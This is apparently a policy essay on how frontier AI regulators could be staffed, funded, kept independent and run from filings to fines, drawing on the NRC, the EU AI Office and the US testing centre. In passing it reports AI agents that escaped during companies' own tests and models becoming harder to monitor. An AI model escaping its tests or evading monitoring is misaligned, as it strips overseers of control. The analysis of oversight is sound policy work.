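The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a useful comparison because it also supervises a small number of expensive, technically difficult operations to prevent accidents. In 2024 it had roughly 2,900 staff and a budget of about $950 million, when the United States had 94 working power reactors. That is about 30 people per reactor, though many of them deal with fuel, waste or medical materials. With 30 people per developer, a frontier AI regulator overseeing six very large developers would have 180 staff. This is close to Touzet's number for the EU, but reactors and AI companies are too different for the match to support either estimate.

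An AI regulator may learn more from where the NRC places its inspectors than from the agency's size. The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant, where they can walk around, read the logs and talk to operators without arranging a visit. Placing two at each of six AI developers would take 12 people and cost $3.6 million a year on the earlier assumption. They could watch a model in training and see how the company used it internally, which a review before release would mostly miss. They would need support from specialists, because no pair of inspectors can judge both a cyberattack test and a biology test. Residents can grow too friendly with the company, so the NRC rotates them after some years.

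Nuclear reactors change slowly, so an inspector's knowledge of one stays useful for decades, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within a year. An AI regulator would therefore need fewer people than a nuclear regulator to inspect ageing equipment, but more time for training and research.

Even the NRC has trouble with pay. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave it new powers to hire specialists and pay them more. The *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate amendment, has a further section on the pay of the NRC's career appointees. An AI regulator should have such powers from the start, since it will compete for staff with richer employers than those in the nuclear industry.

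### Special pay, secondment and contractors

The normal hiring process is slow, and the jobs pay badly. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, criticizes rigid ranking systems and interview quotas, and argues that strong protection against dismissal makes agencies reluctant to hire at all. Congress has allowed the government's personnel office to give some agencies "direct-hire authority", which lets them skip the ranking. The ranking rules exist to stop officials from hiring friends, so a regulator that skips them should at least have outside experts check candidates' technical skills.

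Paying 36 evaluators $150,000 more each would cost $5.4 million a year, only about 5% of the computing cost of a single $100 million training run. But it would take up more than half of CAISSI's current budget, and other staff might resent colleagues who earned twice as much. The higher salaries would still be worth less than the shares developers offer their staff. They would probably help most with mid-career people who want to do public work but have a mortgage.

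Secondment borrows experts from another employer for a fixed time. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profits for two years, extendable to four, but not from ordinary companies. This excludes developers' current employees, who would know the systems best but have the clearest conflict of interest. Short stays are also inefficient. If a newcomer needs six months to become useful and leaves after two years, 36 secondees do the work of about 27 experienced staff. Secondment suits specialists the regulator needs only occasionally, such as a virologist to design one set of tests.

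Contracted evaluators can start sooner than new civil servants, and one firm can serve several governments. Developers already use such firms, but the Associated Press notes that developers can limit the firms' access and drop them. If the regulator hired the firms, developers could not drop them, and a statute could guarantee access. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is probably right for tests that use classified information but less convincing for other tests, because firms add capacity when customers pay for it.

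Officials would still have to make the final decisions, and they need to know enough to recognise a poor report. A regulator that contracted out everything would save on salaries at first, but nobody on its staff could tell whether the contractors were right. A sensible mix might be a permanent core of 30 to 50 well-paid evaluators, with contractors for busy months and secondees for rare specialisms.

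### Taxes, fees or a levy

Taxpayers fund most of the existing bodies, which keeps the companies' money out of the regulators' budgets. For the US government, $100 million a year is a small sum, about 30 cents per American. But legislators decide the amount every year, so even if they authorised $100 million, as in the June draft, they could later provide only a tenth of it.

A regulator can charge a company a fee for a particular service. The NRC recovers nearly all its budget through fees, which include an hourly charge of a little over $300 for work on a specific application and separate annual fees. At $300 an hour, a 1,440-hour model review would cost the developer $432,000, and a 3,600-hour review $1.08 million. A company that has spent $100 million on training could afford either.

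But with a fee for each release, the regulator's income would fall if developers stopped releasing models after an accident, just when it had most to investigate. If releases dropped from 40 to 20, a regulator funded entirely by such fees would lose half its income, while its salary costs would barely change. The fees would also give companies a small extra reason to keep powerful models for internal use, where outsiders see less of them.

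A levy avoids both problems because every large developer pays each year whether or not it releases anything. Suppose Congress wanted $100 million a year from six very large developers, each of which spent only the minimum for that tier, $10 billion over three years. The levy would be 0.5% of their combined AI spending of $20 billion a year. Developers often spend much more, which would lower the rate. Industry money brings the conflicts of interest described earlier, but companies could not threaten to withhold a compulsory levy set by a formula in the statute.

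An American agency funded by fees or a levy still depends on Congress, which sets the NRC's budget each year even though the industry repays most of it. Such funding does make the budget easier to defend, because cutting it saves taxpayers almost nothing. But it can't pay for setting up the office, since a regulator can't collect money before it has rules, a register and someone to send the bills. Congress would have to fund about the first two years from taxes, and could then move the permanent costs to a levy and charge an hourly fee for unusually long reviews.

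## Running supervision from first filing to penalty

Supervision usually runs in a cycle that starts when the developer files its safety framework and incident reports. Officials decide what deserves attention, ask questions, test the answers and order changes, and they can fine a developer that has broken the law. The developer holds most of the evidence, so it can often slow officials down without openly refusing to cooperate.

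| Step | Evidence the regulator needs | How a company can delay or mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Receive filings | Dated frameworks; incident reports with the underlying logs | Describe plans as if they were working safeguards; report late |
| Choose priorities | Comparable facts about every developer's models and incidents | Send a lot about one fashionable risk and little about the rest |
| Ask questions | Complete answers from someone with authority to give them | Answer narrowly; bury the answer in documents; ask for more time |
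| Test claims | The model that customers use, and the company's own test results | Supply a different version, or access too slow for serious testing |
| Require changes | A measured weakness and a way to check the repair | Fix the example that testers found but not the underlying fault |
| Penalise | Proof of what the company did and what its managers knew | Claim secrecy over documents; dispute every finding |

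The EU's AI Office is the best-documented case, although in public it has reached only the third step.

### What companies file

Developers of the most advanced models have had to deal with the Office since August 2025, a year before it could punish them. Most of the large ones signed the EU's code of practice for GPAI models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. A company outside the code has to show compliance another way, which makes its filings harder to compare with its competitors'.

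The year of cooperation had mixed results. An official complained in March that larger providers hesitated to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger companies were holding back even on the training data summary that the law already required.

A safety framework mostly describes what a company intends to do. "We test for biological misuse before release" could mean three months of work by specialists or one afternoon. To tell which, officials need the date of each test, the model version, the result, and what managers decided after seeing it.

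The Office also has sources of information that the developer doesn't control. The developer's staff can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. Businesses that build products on a model can complain about its provider, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but a small business may still hesitate to accuse a supplier it can't replace.

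### Choosing what to examine

The Office cannot look closely at every filing. A Commission official told Soares in July that the Office had 38 people on its AI safety team and 34 on its regulation and compliance team. A further 38 posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

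In November the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology as one of its two co-chairs, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The position gives her a formal channel for her view that regulators shouldn't spend all their effort on cybersecurity and loss of control.

Lazaro Cabrera's warning is the more pressing one, judging by the questions officials say the Office has asked so far. Apart from copyright, they concern security, outside testing, monitoring, and agents that escaped from tests. The Act's systemic risks also include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

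Incidents are a biased guide to danger. An agent that breaks into another company's computers leaves traces, and the victim has good reason to complain, but a model that gives a terrorist useful advice on biology may leave no sign until an attack. To keep companies and news coverage from determining its priorities, the Office could reserve a fifth of the safety team's time, or about eight people, for risks that have produced no recent incident.

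### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained the power, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also quoted Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the Commission had first used its powers that week.

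The later date may come from a LinkedIn post Virkkunen published the following weekend. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions the post in reporting the Commission's public confirmation of 1 September. As reported, that confirmation did not include the recipients' names or the date the letters were sent, so the evidence for that date comes from Mätzler and the reports of 26 August.

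The companies had to reply. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a provider "shall supply the information requested", and its *Article 101* allows a fine for failing to do so. The confusion about this probably comes from the letters' title, "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a "simple" request about an AI *system*, such as a chatbot, which the Office supervises under a different article. Article 91 has no such exception for models. Virkkunen had also said before August that these requests would become mandatory, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Commission could prevent the misunderstanding by dropping the word "simple".

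Mondaq describes two sets of letters. One asked developers of advanced models how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models already on the market. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined the informal dialogues. Mondaq says more than 30 companies received the second set, but Borak and The Star give that figure for all the requests.

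A provider can lawfully gain time in several ways. It can ask for more time to respond, and the Commission, which sets the deadline, may extend it if the request gives reasons and arrives before the deadline expires. The provider can also answer only the literal question. If officials ask whether outside experts tested a model, it can truthfully say yes even if the experts had two days and saw an early version. Officials would learn more by requesting the contract, the dates, the level of access and the full report.

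### The November questions about safety incidents

On Friday 6 November the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen explained them to Portuguese journalists in Lisbon the following Monday. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been, which occurred in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk notes that the Office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

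Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents as the law requires. But the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A larger fine won't solve that problem, which is different from concealment. A company can only report what its monitoring detects, so the regulator has to examine the monitoring as well as the reports.

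Press reports can help officials estimate how many incidents are missing. Suppose a company reports eight incidents in a year, journalists and victims independently reveal five, and two appear on both lists. The company has then reported two of the five that outsiders found, or 40%. If it reported 40% of all incidents, the total is about

8 × 5 ÷ 2 = 20,

and nine of them are on neither list. Biologists use this method to count fish. It tends to give too low a figure here, because a dramatic incident is more likely than a minor one to reach both the regulator and the press. With numbers this small the result is very rough, but it would still tell the Office whether the missing incidents were likely to be a few or most of them.

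Accounts differ on when the Office began asking about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) repeats a Euronews report from 14 October that the requests already concerned the summer's attacks and that the Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Virkkunen says the August letters covered general safety practices and the specific questions followed in November. Her account is better evidence of what the Office asked, though the letters are not public.

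Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The dispute probably arises because the agents escaped during the companies' own tests, and the Act largely does not regulate purely internal processes. The Commission can reply that a provider of a systemic-risk model must manage its risks throughout the model's life, including before release. The companies did report the incidents, but that does not settle the question, because a cautious lawyer would advise reporting even if the duty was doubtful.

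### Why self-declared compliance is weak evidence

In a November open letter that Uuk describes, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results.

A declaration is weak evidence because a careless company will usually make the same one as a careful company. Suppose that 70% of developers have adequate safeguards and all of them say so, but so do 90% of the rest. Once a developer has declared that its safeguards are adequate, the chance that this is true is

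0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 72%,

hardly better than the 70% that officials would have assumed without asking. Now suppose that an outside test passes 95% of the adequate developers and 30% of the others. A developer that passes has an 88% chance of being adequate (0.665 ÷ 0.755). The test is far from perfect, but it moves the estimate much further.

The 90% could be wrong without anyone lying. The company chooses which tests to run and when to stop, and the people who judge the results want to release the model. Companies can misreport even fairly simple facts. For chemical security, the US government used to rank facilities by danger partly using each facility's own calculation of how far away a toxic cloud could cause serious harm. In 2015 Congress's audit office estimated that 44% of the facilities with a toxic-release threat had misreported that distance.

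Declarations are still useful because they commit a company to a statement that officials can check later. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives a misleading answer.

The Office needs access to the model to test the claims itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the European Commission demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, including the weights. The Commission can make the provider switch off any logs that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The provider may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, such as allowing only a few questions an hour.

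A company could still hand over a version with better safeguards than the one it sells. Officials can guard against this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights they test with one taken from the servers customers use. The regulation allows access to those servers.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contract they had with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may exclude many of the best candidates, because developers are the main customers of private evaluation firms.

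### Testing by agreement in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models since 2023 without any power to demand access to them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of the main developers had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

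Cooperation then improved. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and published their findings. In 2025 OpenAI let the institute examine the safeguards meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The testers received versions with some protections removed, along with unpublished internal policies. OpenAI said the testers sent it more than a dozen vulnerability reports, some of which led to engineering fixes.

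This access is about as extensive as the new EU regulation allows, and OpenAI granted it without a legal order. Engineers who want a test to succeed will also explain how their system works, and a law can't easily make them explain it well. By the end of 2025 the institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, so testing by agreement did not stop it from reaching unwelcome conclusions.

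The weakness of testing by agreement is that the developer chooses which model to share, how long before release, and with what protections removed. The public record mostly covers tests that companies agreed to, so it offers little evidence of what the institute would have found at a company that refused. The British experience supports testing by agreement as the normal method, backed by a reserve power to compel access, which Britain lacks.

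### What RAND found in other industries

Other dangerous industries have had rules backed by checks and penalties for much longer than AI has. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American regimes for enforcing security standards, including ones in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries. They also interviewed experts from government, cybersecurity and the AI industry.

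They identified four elements that a regime needs: leadership and institutional capacity, clear security requirements, verification (audits, inspections and reporting duties), and enforcement (penalties and the loss of benefits, such as permission to sell to the government). Where one or more was poorly developed, fewer companies complied and security gaps were more frequent.

A regime needs both large fines and a good chance of detecting violations. Suppose a company could save $50 million by skipping a safeguard and would face the maximum fine of $360 million if caught. Skipping it pays unless the chance of being caught is above about 14% (50 ÷ 360). If officials only read the company's own reports and would catch it 5% of the time, the expected fine is $18 million. Doubling the maximum fine would raise that to $36 million, still less than the company saves. Raising the chance of detection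 to 20% instead would raise it to $72 million without any change in the law.

The choice of cases limits what the comparison can prove. The researchers describe the seven cases as diverse, but drew them all from high-risk industries where a federal agency or an industry consortium enforced common standards. In each case, somebody had already concluded that market forces were not enough. Without similar industries that had no such regime to compare against, the study can't measure how much security the regimes added. It also covers protection against theft, misuse and attack, which is easier to specify than whether a model will behave safely.

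Mitch and colleagues then used these lessons to rate four approaches for AI. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements.

| Approach | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for sale to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
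| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

Their version of the first approach includes in-person inspections and mock cyberattacks by government testers. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages a mock armed attack on each American nuclear power plant at least every three years to see whether the guards can stop it, instead of relying on the plant's security plan.

According to Mondaq, the EU's AI Office can inspect premises and interview people when it investigates the AI systems it supervises. For the models underneath, Mondaq lists only requests for information, evaluations and orders. The Office could therefore visit a company to investigate its chatbot, but might not be able to do so to investigate an unreleased model. If the summer's incidents fall under the Act, that gap may be a problem for the Office, because the evidence is in the companies' internal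 testing systems.

### From a finding to a fine

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any model evaluation, corrective order, fine or formal proceedings against a provider under the GPAI rules, although some headlines called its requests for information an investigation. The Commission could be evaluating a model without having announced it. Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that investigations were possible.

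It is too early to conclude much from the absence of a fine, because even a quick case takes months. The table applies an invented timetable to the requests of 24 August. The only period taken from the regulation is the 21-day minimum for the company's observations.

| Step | Days | Complete by |
|---|---|---|
| Company answers the request | 30 | 23 September 2026 |
| Office analyses the answer | 30 | 23 October |
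| Company provides access to the model | 14 | 6 November |
| Office evaluates the model | 42 | 18 December |
| Office writes its preliminary findings | 30 | 17 January 2027 |
| Company responds | 21 | 7 February |
| Commission decides | 60 | 8 April |

On this timetable, the Office would have started testing a model on 6 November. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions that day, so it is active but a little behind a fast schedule. Because a developer may have replaced the model by April, the Office should check whether a fault also affects the successor before closing the case.

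A company can lengthen the last three steps. Its written response is limited to 50 pages, but evidence in annexes doesn't count. It can also label documents as business secrets, which obliges officials to weigh each claim before they disclose anything. The regulation lets the Commission require a reason for each claim and treat a document as non-confidential if the company gives none. Delay alone is unlikely to let a company escape a fine, because the Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose one. Each formal step, even a request for information, restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

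If a danger is urgent, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do so, it needs an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act and evidence of a risk of serious damage. It is unlikely to have that evidence if it has only read the company's answers.

Whenever officials order a company to change a safeguard, they need to retest it with attacks the company hasn't seen. If testers report 20 prompts that defeat the safeguard, the company can block those 20 in a day and leave the weakness in place. Officials could instead disclose ten and keep the other ten for the retest. If the model then blocks all ten disclosed prompts but only two of the others, the company has probably blocked the examples it was shown without fixing the weakness.

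### Early enforcement or constructive dialogue

A Commission official told Soares that the Office planned to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The European Commission calls its compliance meetings a "first tool of choice" and expected them to intensify after August 2026. Before its enforcement powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Touzet argued that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The three-month mark passed in early November 2026, and the six-month mark falls in early February 2027.

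Dialogue has advantages for the Office, which is new and still learning how to test these models. Engineers may admit uncertainty in a meeting but leave it out of a formal reply, and a company can fix a fault in the time lawyers would take to argue about it. An early fine would encourage other providers to resist if a court cancelled it. It would also provoke the US government, since President Trump has already threatened retaliation over an EU fine against Google under a different law.

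The drawback is that a company can keep talking indefinitely, and outsiders can't tell whether the talks achieve anything. The record so far supports the campaigners on one point. When officials had no enforcement powers, they complained that the largest providers held back information. After the formal requests, Virkkunen said every company had answered. The prospect of a fine probably helped, though she did not say how good the answers were, and the companies may have cooperated partly because of the summer's attacks.

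The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. The July letter asked for penalties "in appropriate circumstances", and the groups behind the November letter want the Office to go through the whole sequence from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. A dialogue can be part of that sequence if it has a deadline. The Office could give a provider 60 days to resolve a problem informally, then demand access to the model if the problem remains. It could also publish the number of dialogues, requests and evaluations under way, without naming the companies, so the public could see some activity before there was a case to announce.

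An early evaluation would be more useful than an early fine, because it would give the Office its own evidence and show providers that someone checks their answers. If the Commission wants a quick penalty, the easiest target is a company that still hasn't published a summary of its training data, since anyone can see whether the summary exists. Such a case would establish that the rules are binding, but not whether the company's model was safe. A regulator short of staff could easily end up pursuing the violations that are simplest to prove.

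## Keeping the regulator independent through changes of government and industry pressure

An investigation of an AI company can outlast the government that started it. The next president or minister may want the regulator to leave companies alone or to target one of them, and the companies will lobby whoever is in office. The American testing centre is the fullest example so far of what a change of government can do.

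### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in NIST, the standards agency. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office. That June the Commerce Secretary renamed the institute CAISI. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the renaming as a shift of emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

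Three people led the centre between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, who had worked for Anthropic, lost the job within days. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him and resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head while keeping his main job.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. In September Trump began to promote the term "super intelligence", and the centre was renamed CAISSI. NIST's main AI page, which dates from 2017, is now titled "Super intelligence" and shows an edit on 30 September. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the centre's officials had been told to report informally to a White House office.

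The evidence for these events varies in strength.

| Event in 2026 | Evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Burns's departure, April | Several news reports | Whether the reported reason is right |
| Fall's resignation, July | A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed it | Why he left |
| End of public reports, by August | Associated Press; questions from Congress | Who decided to stop, and why |
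| New name, September | NIST's own pages | Nothing important |
| Informal reporting to the White House | Two unnamed former officials, speaking to the Associated Press | Which office, what staff tell it, and whether it has changed any findings |

MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Commerce gave no reason for Fall's exit, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

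ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carries the same Associated Press article about the White House, so it is not a second source. The two former officials knew of the conversations but no longer worked there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings, but nobody has published evidence that this has happened. The end of publication is a firmer reason for concern, because outsiders can't tell whether anyone has changed a private report.

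### The case for closeness to the president

The Associated Press reports that some people think the centre would gain from being closer to Trump, because that could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A small office inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, whereas the White House can tell every department to stop using a model that fails a test.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force might also help with hiring, because one of its leaders, Scott Kupor, also runs the government's personnel office, which can let agencies hire faster. In October, Kupor said the force was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

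Britain's experience offers some support for the argument. Its AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million and a chair who reported to the prime minister. That backing helped it recruit quickly, and it later published its work.

But the prime minister at the time wanted Britain to be known for testing AI. Trump has dismissed warnings about AI, so he may be less keen to publicise a frightening result. His support can't guarantee funding, because Congress sets the centre's budget.

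Secrecy is another risk. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that choosing an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official to lead the force frames model safety as a national-security matter. Results might then stay secret even if nobody wanted to protect a company.

Reporting formally could give the centre most of the benefits of closeness with less of the risk. The White House and the relevant committees of Congress would receive each report on the same day, with a classified annex where necessary. An official who wanted a finding changed would then have to ask before the report went out or dispute it openly afterwards.

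### What each legal protection prevents

A legislature has five common ways to protect a public body from political pressure.

| Protection | What it prevents | How a government can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | A new leader replacing everyone at once | Press officials to resign |
| Limits on dismissal | Firing someone over an unwelcome finding | Allege misconduct |
| Confirmation by the legislature | Appointing an unsuitable person without scrutiny | Leave an acting head in charge |
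| A duty to publish | Hiding results | Classify them, delay them or stop testing |
| Protected funding | Cutting the budget as a punishment | Block hiring or transfer staff |

Fixed terms work best when they are longer than the president's and end in different years. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five commissioners with seven-year terms. If nobody left early, a president would fill about 2.9 seats in four years (5 × 4 ÷ 7) and would gain a majority only towards the end of the term. But a president who can dismiss commissioners at will could remove all five on the first day.

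None of these protections applied to the testing centre. A confirmation hearing would probably have brought up Burns's work for Anthropic before he started, and senators could have decided openly whether it disqualified him. A duty to publish would have helped most. H.R. 9363, the bill to establish the centre in law, would let its director publish evaluations. Congress could instead require publication within 60 days of each test, with a written reason for anything left out.

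### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026, American regulators lost much of their protection against dismissal when six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the president's power to fire FTC commissioners.

The law had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court had upheld the same restriction in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, and it now overruled what remained of that decision.

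The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who answers to the voters for how officials use it and must therefore be able to remove them. The justices then pointed to the FTC's executive powers to write binding rules, decide cases against companies itself, and sue in federal court.

Almost any frontier AI regulator would have at least one of these powers. The Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, for instance, would write rules for developers. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) notes that the dissent lists the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt. Both have served as models for AI regulation, but a legislator who copies their structure can no longer count on the new regulator having the same independence.

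The decision leaves several matters open:

- **Bodies without executive power.** Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work. The Court distinguished the power to sue from powers to investigate and inform.
- **Lower officials.** The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says it is unclear whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a department head. An Under Secretary chosen by the Commerce Secretary might be one, but the precedents mainly protect officers with limited duties who don't make policy.
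- **Ordinary civil servants.** The legal scholar Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents support them. The evaluators who test models depend on those protections.
- **The Federal Reserve.** The Court treated the central bank as a possible exception because of its history.

Lawyers disagree about how far the last exception goes. The Congressional Research Service reads *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, as upholding the Federal Reserve governors' protection. National Law Review says the Court has not definitively settled the question, and *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let a governor argue her case. The dispute hardly matters for AI because the exception rests on a tradition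 that began with the first national banks, and an AI regulator has no such history.

### What Congress can still do

Congress could put an independent testing body in the legislative branch, alongside its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. The head of that office serves a 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. A similar body for AI could test models by agreement and publish the results, whoever was president. It could not issue orders or licences, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The United States would therefore struggle to give one body both this independence and a regulator's powers.

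Congress can still require Senate confirmation for the regulator, though the July text of the FRONTIER Act does not. Congress can also set procedures. The Congressional Research Service mentions quorum rules, which let a commission act only when enough members are present, and voting rules that require some minority-party support.

Suppose an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four present to act. A president who fired the other two would leave it with three, so it could do nothing until the Senate confirmed a replacement. The quorum rule would stop a president from removing the opposition and then using the commission against a company he disliked. But it would also let a president who wanted no enforcement prevent it by firing two members.

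For a safety regulator, being unable to act may be the greater danger. Congress can reduce it by writing the most important duties into the statute, so that they apply without a commission vote. Developers would still have to report incidents and let their assessors in even if the commission had no quorum. Someone outside the commission should also be able to sue a developer that ignores those duties.

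State regulators are less exposed to dismissal because *Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution. California and New York elect their attorneys general separately from their governors, so neither the governor nor the president can fire them. A president who dislikes their work needs Congress to preempt the state law or a court to strike it down.

### The AI Office and pressure from Washington

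The EU's AI Office is harder for any one politician to control, but it is part of the European Commission and has no independence of its own. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and the European Parliament can remove them only as a group, by a two-thirds vote. But the Commission decides on the Office's fines and also negotiates trade with the United States, so trade concerns could influence those decisions.

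These roles conflicted in July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its powers. According to Soares, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

Such a threat matters because the tariff could cost far more than the fine, as a rough calculation shows. The EU sells around €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all of them would add about €5 billion a year in duties. The maximum fine for the invented Company C, with revenue of €12 billion, is €360 million. A commissioner who thought the fine would provoke the tariff would have to weigh the fine against an annual cost about 14 times as large, most of it falling on industries unrelated to AI.

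The AI Office can't avoid American developers by choosing its cases carefully, because five of the six large signatories of the code of practice that Soares names are American. The only European one is Mistral AI. The Office also can't expect the American testing centre to support a case against an American developer, since part of the centre's job is to oppose burdensome foreign rules.

Moving the EU AI Office into a separate agency would let commissioners truthfully say that they couldn't interfere. But EU case law limits how much discretion the institutions can delegate to an agency, and the US could impose the same tariffs whether the Commission or the agency issued the fine.

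A more modest reform would require the Office to publish its technical conclusions, without business secrets, before the commissioners decide on a penalty. If they then chose not to act, the Parliament could ask why. The Office should also apply the same published tests to Mistral as to its American competitors, which would make accusations of bias easier to answer.

It is too early to say whether the pressure has worked. The Commission announced the Google fine despite American criticism of its digital rules, but it has not yet had time to take a case against an AI developer as far as a fine.

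### How companies influence a regulator

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes regulatory capture as a tendency for regulation to reflect, over time, what a concentrated industry wants, because companies have more money and more at stake than the scattered public. This can happen without bribery. The paper considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know far more about AI than officials do.

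| Channel | How it works | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Officials see only what companies share | Large providers held back from the AI Office before it could compel them | A right to test models; evidence from outsiders |
| Jobs | Officials favour a past or future employer | Developers pay evaluators far more than governments do | Recusal, sale of shares, waiting periods |
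| Lobbying | Executives press political leaders directly | Three executives raised concerns with Trump before he dropped plans for an industry-funded regulator | Public records of meetings |
| Agenda-setting | Companies shape which problems and solutions seem reasonable | Developers publish their own blueprints for legislation | Independent research and advisers |

Assessors can face added financial pressure when they are paid by the developers they assess. Companies can also exert political pressure through lobbying, because an office that answers directly to the president is exposed to anyone who can get a meeting with him.

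Groups outside the AI industry can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health-care providers and many others. They might push a central regulator to restrict AI more than safety requires. A narrow mandate gives some protection, since a regulator limited to catastrophic risks could do little to shield a law firm from competition.

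### What research on capture has found

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. Agenda-setting came up as a channel of influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and information management in nine. The channels that experts mention most often aren't necessarily the ones that change the most laws.

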